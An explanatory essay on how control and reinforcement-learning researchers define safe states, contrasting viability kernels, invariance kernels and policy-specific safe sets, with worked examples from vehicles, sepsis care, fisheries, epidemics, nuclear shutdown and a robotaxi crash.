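# Whether safe states can be defined independently of an agent's future policy

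## States, policies and failure

In control engineering and machine learning, a safe state is, roughly, a situation from which a system can carry on without ending in disaster. Engineers classify the situations that a robot, a car or a learning program might get into as safe or unsafe, and then try to keep the system in the safe ones. Whether a car ten metres from a wall will crash depends on its speed and on what the driver does next. "Safe" has come to cover three different properties: that a driver could still avoid the crash, that no driver could cause it, or that this driver will avoid it. The question is whether a state can usefully be called safe without specifying who will act in it.

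### The model

The usual way to make this precise comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for what it does. In Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the learner and decision-maker is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some state and picks one of the actions available there, and the environment responds with a new state, sometimes by chance. A Markov decision process is the full description of such a setting: the states, the actions open in each, and, for every pair of state and action, the probabilities of the states that can come next. (The textbook version also attaches a reward to each step. Definitions of safety can do without it.)

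One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. In either state, the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and when the battery is low it can also go home and recharge. Searching in the low state sometimes drains the battery completely, and then somebody has to rescue the robot.

In this set-up, a state must include everything about the past that affects the future, which the textbook calls the Markov property. A car's state, for example, must include its speed as well as its position, and perhaps the wetness of the road and the temperature of the brakes. Even with all of that included, the state determines the odds of what comes next only when combined with an action.

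A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. It can be as simple as one action for each state, but it can also choose at random or depend on everything that has happened so far. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) uses this broad definition, in which a policy takes the whole path so far and returns a probability for each available action. Once a policy is fixed, only chance remains open, and the decision process becomes a Markov chain. Each situation then has a single set of probabilities for what follows, so the probability of failure from that situation is well defined.

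Designers specify in advance a failure set, which contains the states that the system must never enter. This is easy enough for a walking robot. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has fallen and lies on the ground. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) determines failure from the distance to an obstacle minus a safety margin, so a robot can count as having failed before it touches anything. Specifying the failure set may be the hardest part of the job for a system whose possible disasters nobody has thought of, but that is a separate problem. Every definition of a safe state discussed here assumes that the failure set has already been specified.

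Researchers often treat failure as permanent. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) assumes that a system which enters the failure set stays there and can take no further actions. This assumption makes little difference, because a state's safety depends only on whether failure ever happens. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, describe a walking robot with obstacles across its path to the goal. The robot may never reach the goal, but it can still be perfectly safe because it need not fall over.

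### Lost before it has failed

A car is heading straight for a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with brakes that can slow it by 8 m/s every second. At full braking it stops in 2.5 seconds. Its average speed over that time is 10 m/s, so it covers 25 m. In general, a car at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop.

Now suppose the wall is 20 m away. The car is not touching anything, so its state is outside the failure set. But even with full braking it would reach the wall at about 9 m/s, and at a higher speed with gentler braking. If there is no room to steer around the wall, a crash is unavoidable. A state outside the failure set can therefore still be unsafe, and a check that only detects collisions would pass this car.

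The stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so the band of lost positions in front of the wall widens quickly. At 40 m/s it is 100 m deep. LaValle's textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* gives a more extreme example, a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall. It also describes a small aeroplane that flies into a network of caves and may then have no manoeuvre that keeps it from eventually hitting the rock. If so, the states from which the plane can no longer avoid entering the cave are also lost, even though it is still in open air. States can also be lost without high speed. Eisele and colleagues describe a robot that has stumbled beyond recovery but has not yet hit the ground, and a car on a slope with an engine too weak to climb back up.

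These states have several names. In *Inevitable Collision States*, Fraichard and Asama use the title phrase for any state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the system takes. Heim and colleagues call a state unviable if it has not failed but failure has become inevitable. This term is more general, since not every failure is a collision. The meaning of "safe" is less settled. Eisele and colleagues apply it to every state outside the failure set, including the stumbling robot's, and note that other authors reserve it for states from which the system can still avoid failure. The second usage is more useful, because under the first "safe" means only "not failed".

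The figure of 25 m, however, assumes a driver who brakes fully. A driver who will brake at only 4 m/s² needs 50 m. If both are travelling at 20 m/s and are 30 m from the wall, the first stops with 5 m to spare and the second hits the wall at nearly 13 m/s. The car, speed, gap and road are the same in both cases, so on any ordinary description the state is the same, but it is safe for only one of the drivers.

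Whether the 30 m gap is lost for every driver depends on why the gentle braker brakes gently. If the brakes are worn and can't deliver more than 4 m/s², any driver needs 50 m to stop, and the 30 m gap is lost just as the 20 m gap was with good brakes. If the brakes are fine and the driver merely dislikes hard stops, the gap is lost only as long as the driver keeps that habit. An onlooker would see the same crash in both cases. Sutton and Barto's rule for telling them apart is that anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, even if it is inside the agent's body, as a robot's motors are. By this rule, worn brakes are part of the environment and a dislike of hard stops is part of the policy, though the line is harder to draw if the driver cannot overcome the dislike.

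### A five-state example

The car has infinitely many states, which makes it awkward for working things out by hand. A vehicle with five states will do instead:

| State | Available actions | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | stay | Dock |
| Road | back, stay or forward | Dock, Road or Ledge |
| Ledge | back or forward | Road or Slide |
| Slide | anything | Crash |
| Crash | none | Crash, permanently |

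The failure set contains only Crash. In this version, each action has exactly one result. Slide corresponds to the car 20 m from the wall, since the vehicle has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing.

Heim and colleagues use a toy model of the same size, in which a spaceship hovers over ground where gravity gets stronger lower down. The ship can fire its thrusters at either of two levels or fall. In the lowest state it has crashed, and in the state just above, it is still in the air but can no longer avoid crashing. One state higher, only one action keeps it from ever crashing, and it can never climb back to where it was. A vehicle on the Ledge, by contrast, can return to the Road.

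Only the Road and the Ledge offer a choice. One has three options and the other has two, so there are six policies that pick a fixed action for each state. If the vehicle's choice can also depend on its history, there are infinitely many policies. It could stay on the Road for a hundred steps and then drive forward, or return from the Ledge twice and go over on the third visit. An observer who watched only the early steps could not tell such a policy from a cautious one.

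The table does not specify which policy the vehicle follows. Two vehicles on the Road could follow different policies. One returns to the Dock at once and stays there, while the other always drives forward and is in Crash three steps later. This leaves open whether the Road is a safe state.

### Three definitions

The answer depends on how one treats the policy. Let p(s, π) stand for the failure probability: the chance of ever reaching the failure set from state s when the agent follows policy π. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this same quantity for a given policy, then takes its lowest value over all policies. Heck and colleagues also take the highest. With "safe" meaning a failure probability of zero, there are three things that calling s a safe state can mean:

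- **Safe for some policy:** p(s, π) = 0 for at least one policy π. These states make up the viability kernel.
- **Safe for every policy:** p(s, π) = 0 for all the policies available to the agent. These states make up the invariance kernel.
- **Safe for the agent's policy:** p(s, π) = 0 for the one policy π that the agent will follow. These states make up the safe set of that policy.

"Safe for some policy" and "safe for every policy" don't refer to any particular policy, so someone who knows the decision process and the failure set could in principle work out which states meet each definition without knowing how the agent will act. Whether a state is "safe for the agent's policy" can change when that policy changes.

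None of the three definitions is simply a mistake. The 30 m gap is safe for some policy even when the gentle braker is at the wheel and a few seconds from hitting the wall, because this definition concerns only what the car could do. "Safe for every policy" would protect against any driver, but no car rolling towards a wall meets that standard, even from a kilometre away, because one possible driver never brakes. "Safe for the agent's policy" gives the right answer for both drivers, but it requires knowing who is driving for as long as the guarantee is meant to last.

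Published definitions differ, occasionally within a single text, on whether a state's safety depends on the agent's future policy. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) introduces safety filters, components that check a controller's actions and replace unsafe ones. It holds that a meaningful definition must cover whether the safety constraints will continue to hold "with a particular control law", an engineering term for a policy. It also describes the viability kernel, which depends on no particular control law, as the largest achievable safe set. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes viable states from safe controllers. A state is viable if some controller avoids failure from it, and a controller is safe for a given state if it avoids failure when started there. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*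 (2026) fixes the rule of motion from the start and excludes from the safe set any collision-free state from which that rule leads to a collision, even if another rule would avoid it. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the dependence on policy most explicit, holding that what can be guaranteed depends on the combination of state, constraint and policy.

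The choice of definition matters in practice when a constrained agent's policy will change, as any learning system's does. Yang and colleagues trained a program to brake a simulated car, with a maximum deceleration of 10 m/s², and tracked the region in which its policy could keep meeting the constraints. The region expanded during training, although the car and the obstacle stayed the same. Their training method favours expansion, but an update made for some other purpose could shrink the region, and a list of states certified as safe for last month's policy would then include some that are no longer safe. A constraint that refers to no particular policy does not go out of date when the policy changes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if training starts inside the largest set a controller can keep the system in, and a suitable filter replaces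 unsafe actions, the system never leaves that set, whatever sequence of policies the learning algorithm produces. Without a filter, an agent that starts in the set can still fail if it follows a different policy from the one that would keep it safe.

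## States from which at least one policy stays safe

The set of states from which at least one policy stays safe is called the "viability kernel". The term comes from the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, whose 1991 book *Viability Theory* studies systems that must stay within limits for as long as they run. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (De Lara, Ocaña and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to fishing. There, a state is a pair of fish stocks, and it is viable if some way of setting the catches keeps both stocks above a minimum forever.

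If the number of states is finite, a short procedure finds the kernel without examining any complete policy, even though there are infinitely many policies and each runs forever.

### Deleting the lost states

1. Start with all the states outside the failure set.
2. Delete every state from which no action leads to a state that is still in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

If an action can have several results by chance, it only counts when all of its possible results are still in the set.

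For the five-state vehicle, the set starts as Dock, Road, Ledge and Slide. The first pass removes the Slide, because every action there leads to Crash. The other three remain because the vehicle can stay in the Dock, stay on the Road, or go back from the Ledge. The second pass removes nothing. Driving forward from the Ledge now leads outside the set, but the vehicle can still go back. The kernel is therefore Dock, Road and Ledge. If the vehicle could not go back from the Ledge, the second pass would remove the Ledge too, but the Road would remain because the vehicle could stay there.

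After k passes, the remaining states are those from which the agent can avoid failure for at least k steps. Stopping early therefore gives a set that is too large, because it includes states from which failure is delayed but unavoidable. With n states, at most n passes delete anything. With infinitely many states, the procedure may never finish, and De Lara and colleagues note that even its limit equals the kernel only under certain conditions.

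A set of non-failed states lies inside the kernel if every state in it has an action that leads back into the set. The Dock alone is such a set. For a complicated system, finding a set like this is often the practical approach, because an engineer can prove that a small region is safe without knowing how far the kernel extends beyond it.

The procedure also yields a policy. Each remaining state has at least one action that leads to another remaining state, so an agent that always picks such an action never fails. This policy needs no memory. The definition allows a different policy for each state in the kernel, but when the agent can observe the state exactly, this one works from all of them.

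### Viable actions

The kernel can be used to classify actions as well as states. Heim and colleagues call a state-action pair viable if taking the action in that state leads into the kernel. The five-state vehicle has five viable pairs: staying in the Dock, all three actions on the Road, and going back from the Ledge. Driving forward from the Ledge is not viable, although the vehicle doesn't crash until a step later.

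An agent that starts in the kernel and takes only viable actions stays in the kernel, and it always has another viable action to take. A single non-viable action makes failure unavoidable or, if chance plays a part, possible whatever the agent does afterwards. So to guarantee safety, a rule must forbid every non-viable action in the kernel, but it doesn't need to forbid any viable ones. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* formalizes this by defining a control constraint as a set of state-action pairs in which every permitted action leads to a state that also has a permitted action. The viable pairs form the largest such set, so they are the loosest constraint that keeps every agent safe. Safety filters use this set, or an approximation of it, to decide which actions to block.

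Making a rule stricter doesn't necessarily make it safe. Suppose a rule permits the vehicle to drive forward on the Road but permits no action on the Ledge. Every action it permits is viable, but it leaves the vehicle on the Ledge, where whatever the vehicle does next is outside the rule.

A rule that only has to work for one known policy can permit more than the viable pairs. A vehicle that always turns back at the Ledge needs no rule against driving forward there. *On exploration requirements* proves more generally that a constraint on a known policy can safely permit fatal actions, provided that the policy would always prefer some permitted viable action to them. Such a constraint may fail once the policy changes.

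### Disturbances

So far each of the vehicle's actions has had one certain result. Now suppose a gust of wind can push the vehicle onto the Slide while it is reversing off the Ledge. The procedure deletes the Slide on the first pass and the Ledge on the second, because neither action on the Ledge is now sure to avoid the Slide. The kernel shrinks to Dock and Road, and driving forward from the Road is no longer viable.

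If "safe" means a failure probability of exactly zero, any chance of a gust, even one in a million, makes the Ledge unsafe, just as an opponent in control of the wind would. Engineers therefore often treat disturbances as an adversary's moves and require one policy that works against all of them.

A policy can react to what has already happened, so this requirement doesn't demand a fixed list of actions that would work in any wind. But whether a state is safe can depend on whether the agent acts before or after the disturbance. For example, a vehicle that tips over unless it leans into each gust is safe if it can feel the gust before leaning, but unsafe if it has to guess. Derajić gives the disturbance the advantage by allowing it to react instantly to the agent's action, but not to anticipate later ones. A state that is safe under this assumption is also safe against any disturbance with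 less information.

### A margin instead of a yes or no

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method that replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number. Let l(s) be the distance from state s to the failure set, positive outside the set and zero or negative inside it. The value V(s) is the closest the system ever comes to failure when the agent does as well as it can against the worst disturbance:

V(s) = max over policies, min over disturbances, min over all times t of l(s_t)

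In the standard interpretation, given in *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026), the agent can avoid the failure set if V(s) is positive, but if V(s) is zero or negative, the disturbance can force a failure whatever the agent does.

For the car at 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall, l is 30 m and V is 5 m, because a driver who brakes fully stops 5 m short. Here V is the distance minus the stopping distance v²/2a, as long as the result is positive. Derajić points out that V can never exceed the present distance to failure, so it can always be written as that distance minus a correction for how the robot moves.

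When time runs in steps, V follows from a recursion. The smallest margin from now on is either the margin at this moment or the smallest margin later, so

V₀(s) = l(s)

Vₖ₊₁(s) = min { l(s), maxₐ min_d Vₖ(s′) }

where s′ is the state that follows s under action a and disturbance d. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses recursions of this type, known as Bellman-Isaacs recursions. To try it on the five-state vehicle without the wind, let l be 4 for the Dock, 3 for the Road, 2 for the Ledge, 1 for the Slide and 0 for Crash. One pass lowers the Slide's value from 1 to 0, and a second pass changes nothing. The states with positive values are Dock, Road and Ledge, the same three as before. In general, the states with a positive value after k passes are exactly the ones left after k rounds of deletion.

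In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, which classical solvers handle by dividing the state space into a grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. With 100 points for each quantity, the grid has a million points for three quantities, a trillion for six, and 10²⁶ for 13. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial on the method, says this growth makes direct computation intractable in most cases.

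Recent work trains neural networks to approximate V instead. Derajić's dissertation uses this method for systems with up to 13 state variables, but Derajić stresses that a learned function does not automatically inherit the exact function's guarantee. Paudel and Borquez were able to compare a network with a grid solution on part of one problem, and the two unsafe regions overlapped by 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The match is close, but the errors lie near the boundary, where accuracy matters most for control. For most real machines, engineers work with an estimate of the kernel.

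### Inevitable collision states

If the failure set consists of collisions, the non-failed states outside the kernel are the inevitable collision states that Fraichard and Asama introduced in 2004. *Inevitable Collision States* covers moving obstacles as well as fixed ones. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) considers a vehicle at speed v and an object coming straight at it at speed w. The vehicle must stop and then reverse until it is moving away as fast as the object approaches, which requires a distance of (v + w)²/2a, compared with v²/2a for a fixed obstacle. For the car with good brakes at 20 m/s, a truck approaching at 10 m/s raises the required distance from 25 m to about 56 m.

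Fraichard then examined collision avoidance methods on robots that had already worked among the public. Four museum and exhibition guides, Rackham, Rhino, Minerva and Robox, used methods that treat moving people as stationary. MAid, an automated wheelchair tested in the concourse of Ulm's central station, allowed for movement but accepted velocities that would lead to a collision if the collision was more than a fixed time away. Such a cut-off can let a vehicle enter a state where it can no longer avoid a collision. None of these methods could guarantee that the robot would stay out of these inevitable collision states.

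Yet the robots had run in crowds for long periods without noticeable collisions. Fraichard conjectures that they did so only because people kept out of their way, and that among blind people they might have hit someone. He ran no experiment to check this, but it fits the way the methods work. If he is right, many of the robots' states were in the kernel only if we assume that visitors step aside.

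*Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) later adapted the concept to aircraft, which can't use Fraichard's remedy of stopping. In that paper, a state is acceptable only if the aircraft has a flyable path of infinite length that never meets the terrain.

### Dead ends in sepsis treatment

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, applied the idea to intensive care. They defined a medical dead end as a condition from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. They used the hospital records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. Each four-hour time step had 25 possible treatments, which combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

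One neural network learned from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else. The best achievable value in a state s is then −min p(s, π) over all treatment policies π, where p(s, π) is the probability of death from s under π. This value is −1 exactly when the patient is in a dead end. A second network, with a reward of +1 for recovery, served as a cross-check.

Not every state outside the kernel is a dead end. The lowest achievable probability of failure is 0 in the kernel and 1 in a dead end, so a patient who has a 30% chance of dying even with the best possible care is in neither. Every state is either in the kernel or a dead end only when actions have deterministic results, as they do for the five-state vehicle.

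Fatemi and colleagues tested the networks on 2,942 patients held out of the training data. At a strict threshold, the networks flagged as harmful more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. They flagged 2.7% of the non-survivors as already in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. In a smaller comparison of 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors, the estimates for the two groups were similar until shortly before the first flag and diverged after it. Around that time, the doctors could have chosen treatments with better ratings.

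These numbers are evidence that the networks can identify patients in serious danger, but much weaker evidence that they can identify dead ends in the strict sense. Whether a state is a dead end depends on the best of the 25 treatments, but the flags used the median because estimates for rarely tried treatments were unreliable. The first network's strict threshold was −0.25, which, taken literally, means a 25% chance of death rather than certain death. The records also counted as deaths some cases in which doctors disconnected life support or a patient asked to end treatment. A condition could therefore look hopeless partly because the doctors' policy was often to stop treatment there. Fatemi and colleagues warn that the flags do not identify dead ends exactly, and that nobody should withhold treatment because of a flag.

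### What the kernel depends on

The viability kernel does not depend on any particular policy, but several inputs to its calculation describe the agent, so unlike the position of the wall, it is not a fact about the world alone.

The kernel depends most obviously on which actions are available. With worn brakes, the car's kernel is smaller. De Lara and colleagues make the same point about fishing. A fleet that catches two species with the same gear cannot adjust the two catches separately, so fewer pairs of stocks are viable. In the sepsis study, "whatever treatment follows" means any sequence of fluid and vasopressor doses, and antibiotics were not among the options. Adding actions can enlarge the kernel but never shrink it, since the agent can leave the new ones unused. By this definition, even a robot that receives a dangerous new tool is at least as safe as before.

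Whether a state is in the kernel also depends on whether the definition accounts for what the agent knows. For example, a sealed room will flood unless someone enters the right six-digit code at the first attempt. Some policy enters the right code, so the state is in the kernel even if nobody knows the code. To account for that ignorance, the definition must require a single policy that works for all million possible codes, and then the state is not in the kernel. Memory can also determine whether such a policy exists. If a sign early on a road tells drivers which branch of a later fork ends at a cliff, and the fork itself looks the same in either case, a driver who remembers the sign can be safe in both cases. A driver without memory has to make the same choice in both, which is unsafe in one of them.

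Paudel and Borquez measured how much the unsafe region grows when an agent has imperfect knowledge of its situation. They treated the agent's estimate of its situation, together with the uncertainty of that estimate, as the state, and recomputed which states were unsafe. In a simulated chase where the fleeing vehicle had only noisy measurements of its pursuer's position, the unsafe region was on average 13.6 times larger than with exact knowledge at the lowest uncertainty tested, and 37 times larger at the highest. They deliberately chose very noisy sensors and treated measurement errors as an opponent's moves, so these factors are probably well above what a typical robot would face. For a simulated drone flying past an obstacle, the factor was 3.65 at the moments when its safety filter first activated. The drone collided in 70.8% of 2,000 runs with a filter designed for exact knowledge,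 and never collided with a filter that accounted for the uncertainty, at the more cautious of two settings.

The time step has a similar effect. If a barrier can drop in front of the car at any moment, and the car's controller makes a new decision only once a second, the car may travel 20 m before it starts to brake. It then needs 45 m of clear road instead of 25 m, so the kernel is smaller even though the brakes and the road are the same.

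The kernel also depends on assumptions about everything outside the agent, such as the gust on the Ledge and the museum visitors in Fraichard's conjecture. The visitors are agents with their own policies, so a kernel defined without reference to the robot's future policy can still depend heavily on theirs.

Finally, someone has to choose the failure set. For Peru's fishery, De Lara and colleagues set minimum stocks of 7 million tonnes of anchovy and 200,000 tonnes of hake. They also required minimum annual catches, because never fishing would protect the stocks but be of no use to the fishery. In their model, a fishery starting from the 1971 stocks could guarantee annual catches of about 5.4 million tonnes of anchovy and 56,800 tonnes of hake. If a government required larger catches, the same stocks could fall outside the kernel.

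All of these inputs can be settled before anyone knows which policy the agent will follow, so the kernel does not depend on the policy. It is determined by the agent's actuators, sensors, memory and reaction time, together with the environment and its stated limits. Retraining the agent does not change the kernel, as long as what the agent can do, perceive and remember stays the same.

### Whether the agent takes the way out

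In the fishery model, Peru's stocks of 1971 were viable, meaning that some series of catches would have kept them at or above the minimum levels. The actual catches that year were very high, and the stocks then spent fourteen years well below those levels. The model is simple, with two species and no El Niño, and it was fitted to data from those same years, so it can't prove that better management would have saved the stocks.

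Fatemi and colleagues make the same reservation about what they call rescue states, the opposite of dead ends. A patient in a rescue state can recover with certainty, but only if someone finds and gives the right treatment at every later step. In the five-state example, a vehicle that always drives forward is in the kernel on the Road and also on the Ledge, one step before the Slide.

We can therefore conclude much more about states outside the kernel than about states inside it. From a state outside the kernel, no agent with the same abilities can be sure of avoiding failure, and if the environment is deterministic, every such agent will fail. A state inside the kernel is only guaranteed to have at least one policy that avoids failure, so an agent that follows a different policy may still fail.

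## States from which every policy stays safe

From any state in the invariance kernel, every policy keeps the agent safe, so the agent doesn't need to find a particular one. Aubin (1999) observes in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* that viability and invariance coincide if every state has only one possible future. An agent with only one available policy in a world without chance meets this condition, and all three definitions of a safe state then pick out the same states.

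The invariance kernel lies inside the safe set of each policy the agent could follow, and each of those sets lies inside the viability kernel. With finitely many states, the procedures for finding the two kernels differ only in which states each pass deletes. For the invariance kernel, a pass deletes any state with an action that can lead outside the current set, even if its other actions stay inside.

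For the five-state vehicle, the first pass deletes the Slide. The second deletes the Ledge, because the vehicle could drive forward from there onto the Slide, and the third deletes the Road, because the vehicle could drive forward from there onto the Ledge. The fourth deletes nothing, so only the Dock remains, where the vehicle can only stay.

The margin calculation changes in the same way. In the recursion, the agent now minimizes the margin, as the disturbance already did:

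W₀(s) = l(s)

Wₖ₊₁(s) = min { l(s), minₐ min_d Wₖ(s′) }

With the same starting values as before, the Dock keeps its value of 4 and every other state falls to 0. Since the agent and the disturbance now have the same objective, it no longer matters which moves first.

With finitely many states and actions, one policy is enough to determine which states are safe under every policy. Suppose an agent picks its actions at random, with a nonzero chance of picking each available action. If any possible chain of actions and outcomes leads from a state to failure, this agent has some chance of following it. A state is therefore in the invariance kernel exactly when the random agent has zero probability of failure starting from that state.

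So the invariance kernel also depends much less on what the agent knows. Poor sensors and a lack of memory can shrink the viability kernel, but they don't affect the invariance kernel, because the random agent needs neither sensors nor memory. The sealed room that floods unless someone enters the right code is outside the invariance kernel even if the person inside knows the code, since they could still type something else.

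### Adding an action

Suppose an agent gains new actions, while the old ones stay available and have the same effects as before. Let Π be the set of policies it could follow earlier and Π′ the set it can follow now. Every policy in Π is also in Π′, so the lowest achievable failure probability cannot rise and the highest cannot fall:

min over Π′ of p(s, π) ≤ min over Π of p(s, π) ≤ max over Π of p(s, π) ≤ max over Π′ of p(s, π)

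The viability kernel is the set of states where the minimum is zero, so new actions never shrink it. The invariance kernel is the set of states where the maximum is zero, so new actions can remove states from it but never add any.

If the five-state vehicle has a brake that can hold it on the Slide, the Slide joins the viability kernel, which then contains every state except Crash. The invariance kernel is still just the Dock, because the vehicle doesn't have to brake on the Slide. Adding a release action at the Dock that lets the vehicle roll onto the Road doesn't change the viability kernel, since the vehicle can still choose to stay at the Dock. But the vehicle can now get from the Dock to Crash in four steps, so the invariance kernel is empty and no state is safe under every policy.

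The condition about the old actions matters because the inequality no longer applies when the environment changes along with the agent. For example, a heavy new arm can make a robot top-heavy, so that a turn that used to be harmless now tips it over. A new tool can also give other people new options, because they can pick it up too.

In this model, an agent becomes more capable by gaining actions, and each new action can widen the gap between the two kernels. A kitchen robot that can only carry plates can neither put out a fire nor start one. With an extinguisher and control of the stove, it can do both. The robot can then recover from more situations, but fewer are harmless whatever it does. For a very capable agent, almost every state might be safe for some policy and almost none safe for every policy. Neither definition would then separate good situations from bad ones, and the outcome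 would depend almost entirely on the policy the agent follows.

An agent can also become more capable without gaining new actions. A weak language model and a strong one, each with access to a command line, can type the same characters. Random typing has some tiny chance of producing a working cyberattack, so by the strict definition the weak model's states are no safer than the strong one's. The models differ in which sequences they might plausibly produce. To capture this difference, a definition has to refer to a narrower class of policies, those the agent might come to follow, such as policies that come close to achieving some goal. That class can change as the model improves, even if the command line stays the same.

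### An epidemic with an intensive-care limit

In one model of epidemics, both kernels have exact formulas. Avram, Freddi and Goreac (2021), in *Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints and Target Objectives*, consider a government that can influence how fast an infection spreads. The state consists of two numbers, the share s of the population that is still susceptible and the share i that is infected. The government sets the contact rate b, which can be anything from β* under the strictest measures to β with no measures at all. Infected people recover at rate γ and cannot catch the disease again:

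ds/dt = −b s i

di/dt = b s i − γ i

The failure set contains every state in which i exceeds a limit i_M that represents intensive care capacity. Avram and colleagues call the viability kernel the feasible zone and the invariance kernel the all-control zone. They also define a no-effort zone, the set of states from which i stays within the limit if the government never intervenes. This zone is the safe set of one particular policy, so the model contains all three definitions of a safe state.

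If the contact rate stays at b, infections rise as long as s is above γ/b and fall afterwards. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the height of the peak:

peak = i + s − (γ/b) (1 + ln(b s/γ))

The border of the no-effort zone is where this peak equals i_M with b = β, and the border of the feasible zone is where it equals i_M with b = β*. Where s is too low for infections to rise, the only requirement is that i is within the limit now.

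To see how far apart the zones can be, suppose that in a fully susceptible population each infected person infects on average 2 others without measures and 1.25 under the strictest measures. Suppose also that hospitals can cope if at most 5% of people are infected at once.

| Share still susceptible | Highest infected share that is safe for every policy | Highest infected share that is safe for some policy |
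|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 70% | 1.8% | 5% |
| 95% | none | 3.7% |

Late in the epidemic, the government's policy makes no difference to whether the limit holds. Early on, it makes all the difference.

Avram and colleagues prove that the all-control zone and the no-effort zone are the same. If the government lifted all measures now, infections would reach the peak given by the formula above with b = β. Under any contact rate b, that peak changes over time at the rate −γi(1 − b/β), which is never positive. A lockdown therefore can't raise the later peak, even though it leaves more people susceptible. Doing nothing is the worst policy from every state, so if it is safe, every other policy is too.

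Avram and colleagues show that at the border of the feasible zone, if infections could still rise under the strictest measures, only those measures keep the epidemic within the limit. A government there has one safe action left, like the vehicle on the Ledge.

The two borders depend on opposite ends of the government's range. Letting the government close workplaces would lower β* and enlarge only the feasible zone. Allowing large concerts might raise β and shrink only the all-control zone. If the 2 in the example were 2.5 and 70% of people were susceptible, no outbreak, however small, would be safe under every policy.

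A real feasible zone would be smaller, because in the model the government knows the exact number of infected people and can change the contact rate instantly.

### When stopping is not enough

Engineers use the term "safe state" in a sense that falls between the two kernels. In ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, it means an operating mode that a system can enter after a fault and that carries no unreasonable risk. In IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, it means the state of the equipment once safety has been achieved.

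For a circular saw, the safe state is a stationary blade with the power off. Software cannot start the blade while the power is off, so the state is safe under every policy the software might follow, though not under every policy of a person who can switch the power back on. IEC 61508 also notes that some safe states exist only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. Such a state can be in the viability kernel, but it is outside the invariance kernel because the controller could stop controlling the equipment.

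An aircraft in flight is never in a state from which every policy stays safe, because the pilot could steer it into the ground at any moment. An airliner that loses all its engines at 10,000 m can glide for roughly 150 km, but someone has to fly it. Switching everything off is therefore not safe until the aircraft has landed.

A shut-down nuclear reactor is safe under a policy that keeps cooling it, but not under a policy of doing nothing. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive products of earlier fission keep decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat is about 6 to 7% of full power immediately after shutdown, a little over 1% after an hour and about 0.4% after a day. For a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 MW, 0.4% is 12 MW, enough to boil away about 5 litres of water every second. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the three running reactors shut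 down automatically after the earthquake. The tsunami then disabled most of the power supply for cooling, and all three cores melted.

The corresponding term for automated cars is "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk need not be minimal, despite the name. His example is an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped with her underneath.

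The engineering firm Exponent described what happened next in a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and later filed with a California regulator. The taxi stood still for less than a tenth of a second. Its software had wrongly registered a collision from the side, and it was programmed to respond to such a collision by pulling over rather than making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept it from treating its position as an acceptable place to stop. It drove forward about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), dragging the pedestrian. The manoeuvre was meant to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic.

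If the failure set consists only of dragging the pedestrian, the taxi at its first stop was in the viability kernel, because it could have stayed there. It was not in the invariance kernel, because it could also have driven on. Staying put could still have been unsafe in other ways, since another car could have hit the taxi, which is why cars pull over.

The dragging ended when the pedestrian's body made a wheel slip and the software switched to a degraded mode, which is intended for faults in the driving system and only lets the taxi slow to a stop. Koopman says the taxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m). He argues that after a collision like this, it should have needed a remote operator's permission to move at all. Such a rule would remove the taxi's ability to drive on by itself when its assessment of the situation is least likely to be accurate.

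### Removing actions

By the same inequality as for added actions, removing actions can enlarge the invariance kernel but never shrink it. If the five-state vehicle can no longer drive forward from the Ledge, the Dock, the Road and the Ledge are safe for every policy. Designers who cannot predict a policy can still use this method if they control which actions are available.

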